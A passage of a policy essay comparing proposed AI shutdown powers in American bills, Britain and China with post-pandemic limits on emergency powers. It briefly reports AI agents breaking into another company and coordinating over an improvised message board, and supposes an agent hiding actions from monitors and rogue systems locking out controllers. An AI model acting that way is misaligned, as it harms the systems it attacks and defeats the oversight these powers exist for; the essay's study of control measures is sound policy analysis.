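*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

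### Britain and China

An amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would have added an AI shutdown power. The bill suited such a power because it brings large data centres under security rules and lets a minister direct regulated companies on national security grounds. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that the government had rejected calls for such a kill switch. The headline quotes the argument that a British switch would be no defence against superintelligent systems built in the United States.

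That argument is sound for a system that runs abroad and attacks Britain over the internet. It is much weaker for one that runs in a British data centre, where only a British order would have legal force. Ministers may think they already have enough power. The direction power in the bill might cover a shutdown, and the Civil Contingencies Act lets them make emergency regulations.

China has added AI to the emergency system it already uses for earthquakes and epidemics, rather than writing a new power for it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into preparation, monitoring for warning signs, response and rebuilding. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards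 that call for "mass monitoring and prevention". In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply these four phases to generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic real-time monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

Chinese law probably gives officials all the power they would need to turn an AI system off. During a public security incident they may control equipment and the electricity supply in a particular area, which should be enough to shut down a data centre. But Zhang and colleagues found that Chinese AI rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that measures to prevent a catastrophe during a model's development remain underdeveloped. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make developers commit in advance to particular safety measures,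 which would apply once a model crossed a set threshold of dangerous capability.

China has an established response system but lacks a good way to detect an approaching AI catastrophe. The American bills have the same weakness, and they also lack a response system that an AI shutdown could fit into.

### The post-pandemic limits compared

After COVID-19, American states limited their governors' emergency powers in five ways: time limits, termination by the legislature, required consent from other officials, bans on particular orders, and faster or stricter court review. Hardly any of these limits appear in the proposals for AI shutdown powers.

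| Device | AI Kill Switch Act | California's recommendations | China's emergency system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | None | None announced | No fixed limit |
| Legislative termination | None; Congress gets a report | None announced | None; the local legislature's standing committee gets a copy of each order |
| Consent of other officials | Two must be consulted; neither has a veto | None announced | None; a higher level of government can take over |
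| Ban on particular orders | None; orders must be proportionate | None announced | None; measures must fit the harm |
| Court review | Appeals court, with no deadline; order stays in force unless the court suspends it | Order stands during review | No part in the four phases |
| Testing (not a pandemic device) | Voluntary standards; audit after an order | Outsiders verify containment protocols | Drills expected |

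Hashim and colleagues' comparison of the three Commerce Department bills mentions no expiry date or legislative vote for those either. Two safeguards recur: courts can review an order after it takes effect, and someone outside the company helps judge the danger or check the switch. The legislature, which was central to nearly every fight over pandemic powers, has almost no role.

American lawmakers have drafted a shutdown power with stronger limits before. In 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a bill that would have let the president order emergency measures for critical computer networks after declaring a cyber emergency. The measures would have lapsed after 30 days unless the president renewed them, and a committee amendment would have required Congress to approve any extension beyond 120 days. Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch. After Egypt's government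 cut off the internet in January 2011, the sponsors added a clause forbidding a shutdown of the internet, but the bill did not pass.

One reasonable argument for leaving out an expiry date is that a dangerous machine stays dangerous until someone fixes it, whereas a pandemic changes from month to month. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes that killed 346 people, and didn't let it fly again until November 2020. If the order had lapsed after 30 days because Congress hadn't renewed it, the aircraft could have returned to service before it was fixed.

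But the FAA had crash reports, certification standards and decades of practice in deciding when an aircraft was fit to fly. No agency has anything like this for a model that has escaped control. Without an agreed test for turning the system back on, one official could ban it in an evening by issuing a shutdown order with no end date.

Financial regulation offers a middle course. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can suspend trading in a company's shares immediately, without a hearing, for up to ten business days. In the 1970s it kept one company's shares suspended for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not extend a suspension this way without new circumstances. A similar AI shutdown order might last 14 days, giving the government time to collect the evidence it would need to persuade a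 judge to extend the order.

A judge also seems better suited than a legislature to decide whether one company's product stays switched off. Pandemic orders governed everyone, so it made sense for elected members to vote on them. A vote on a single company's product looks more like a trial, and the company would probably argue that it violated the Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, which are laws that punish a named person without a trial. The company might well lose, since the appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 2018 when it came from Kaspersky, a Russian security company whose software Congress had barred from federal computers. For an order to the entire industry, though, the case for a vote is as strong as it was for a lockdown, and none of the drafters has clearly separated the two kinds of order.

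### The fear of permanent emergency

Kevin Frazier argued in 2024 that states should revisit their Cold War continuity clauses. But in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, an October essay for the Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that concern about AI catastrophe could make emergency powers a normal tool for state and federal officials before any emergency has happened. The two positions are compatible because the continuity clauses empower legislatures. Four days after the Cato essay, Klaassen and Frazier objected in Lawfare that it remained dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified.

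The worry that emergency powers will be put to normal use has a recent precedent in President Trump's energy emergency. An AI danger would be easier to invoke than an energy shortage, because developers themselves keep announcing that their next model may be dangerous. Under a loosely worded power, an official could in good faith have declared an emergency over OpenAI's August report on Astra's hacking ability.

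The Kill Switch Act clearly states who decides and lists what the secretary could order, but its definition of losing control is vague. The terms "emergency" in California's proposal and "serious and immediate danger" in SAFE AI are vague about nearly everything.

There seems to be a trade-off between precision and early action. A precise trigger is easiest to write for events that have already happened, like ten deaths or a break-in, but an official who has to wait for them will act late. A trigger that allows action beforehand has to refer to danger, and people will disagree about danger. Anthropic's numbers don't solve this problem, because $1 billion is a precise amount of damage but no one can measure how likely or imminent that damage is.

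Huxiu's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the American bill, describes the same dilemma. Waiting for deaths means using the switch only to clean up afterward, while acting on anomalies risks cutting off services that people depend on. The commentary also raises concerns about every party that might control the switch. The company has a commercial reason to delay, a government might use the power against a rival's industry, and another AI system might share the blind spots of the one it was monitoring.

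Other critics reject shutdown powers altogether. In the Washington Examiner article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), the lawyers Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen treat the rogue system that locks out its human controllers as science fiction and a bad basis for policy. The article appeared on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into another company. That incident made the scenario harder to dismiss, although the agents had not locked anybody out.

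### The case for defining the power in advance

Supporters of a new statute can reply that without one, officials would improvise. Officials already have broad old laws and have shown that they will use them. Postell criticized governors for stretching old statutes in order to argue for limits on executives, but the criticism is also a good reason for legislators to decide what an official may do to an AI system before an emergency, when people are calmer and there is time to hear from those who disagree.

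A statute that named AI systems and authorised their shutdown would also remove most of the major questions problem, because Congress would have clearly granted the power. Lawyers for utilities and cloud companies could consult its text. The people subject to the power would know about it, which could make an order easier to accept.

The reply is flawed, however, because a narrow new law protects people from a broad old one only if it replaces the old one, and nothing in the Kill Switch Act makes it the only route to a shutdown. A secretary who couldn't show a covered incident could ask the Commerce Department to send another export control letter. Of the proposals, only Anthropic's draft is reported to limit the government's power, and its critics like that feature least.

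### A false alarm

Suppose a hospital chain's scheduling agent, built on a popular model, deletes its own activity logs. A monitoring firm reports that the model is hiding its actions, and the homeland security secretary orders the developer to shut the model down nationwide. Three days later, engineers find that the agent deleted the logs after being told to free up disk space.

The order might have been lawful under the Kill Switch Act, since hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt. But the proportionality requirement should have stopped it, because suspending the one account would have been enough, and the bill lists that option. The developer's petition would be answered or denied by default within a week, and after that the company would depend on the court. A secretary unwilling to admit a mistake could keep the model off for a long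 time, including for every hospital, shop and payroll office that used it. A 14-day expiry would limit the shutdown to two weeks.

The June order against Fable was an improvised version of this, if Anthropic is right that the danger was minor. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it. The commerce secretary could not have issued it under the Kill Switch Act, which would give the power to a different department. The bill would also probably have counted researchers finding a way around a model's safeguards as testing. Any order under it would have come with advice from two other officials and a report to Congress.

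So the defined power works better in a false alarm, despite its faults. It would work better still if the petition went to an independent board, as it does for airlines.

### A late response

Had the Kill Switch Act been in force during July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had 15 days from discovering the incident to report it, the same as under California's SB 53. The secretary could have acted sooner by using the bill's subpoena power to demand records from the few companies able to run such agents. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack only on 16 July, and OpenAI found the evidence itself on 20 July, so subpoenas could have saved at most four days, after the attack was already over.

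No wording of the emergency power would have changed that. Colgan and colleagues similarly criticize current proposals in general for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. Stopping a system late is also of limited use because, as Huxiu points out, switching off a model does not recall the instructions it has already sent to other systems, so a payment or a deletion may still go through. Huxiu prefers limits on the actions themselves, such as a cap on any single payment or a delay before a major operation during which a person can cancel it. These limits work without anyone having to decide whether the AI is out of control.

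The defined power would help in a slower attack by a system that its developer still runs. If agents on a developer's own servers were breaking into hospitals in several states, the homeland security secretary could act on the first day, without waiting for ten deaths, because the system would plainly be pursuing a goal nobody intended. An Ohio governor relying on the old statutes could probably do little. But if the agents were running on leased machines, an order to the developer would not shut them down, and Florida's governor, who has a broad old power over the electricity supply, would be better placed to act than the secretary. This is a reason to extend the new power to data centre operators and, until that happens, to keep the old powers despite the risk of misuse that worries Frazier.

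Of the American proposals, SAFE AI comes closest to addressing the problem of acting too late, since government evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed 1,200 agents using an improvised message board. Placing evaluators inside companies would probably be among the measures that take 18 months to start. The commerce secretary's power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but for those 18 months he would mostly have to rely on the companies to tell him when to use it.
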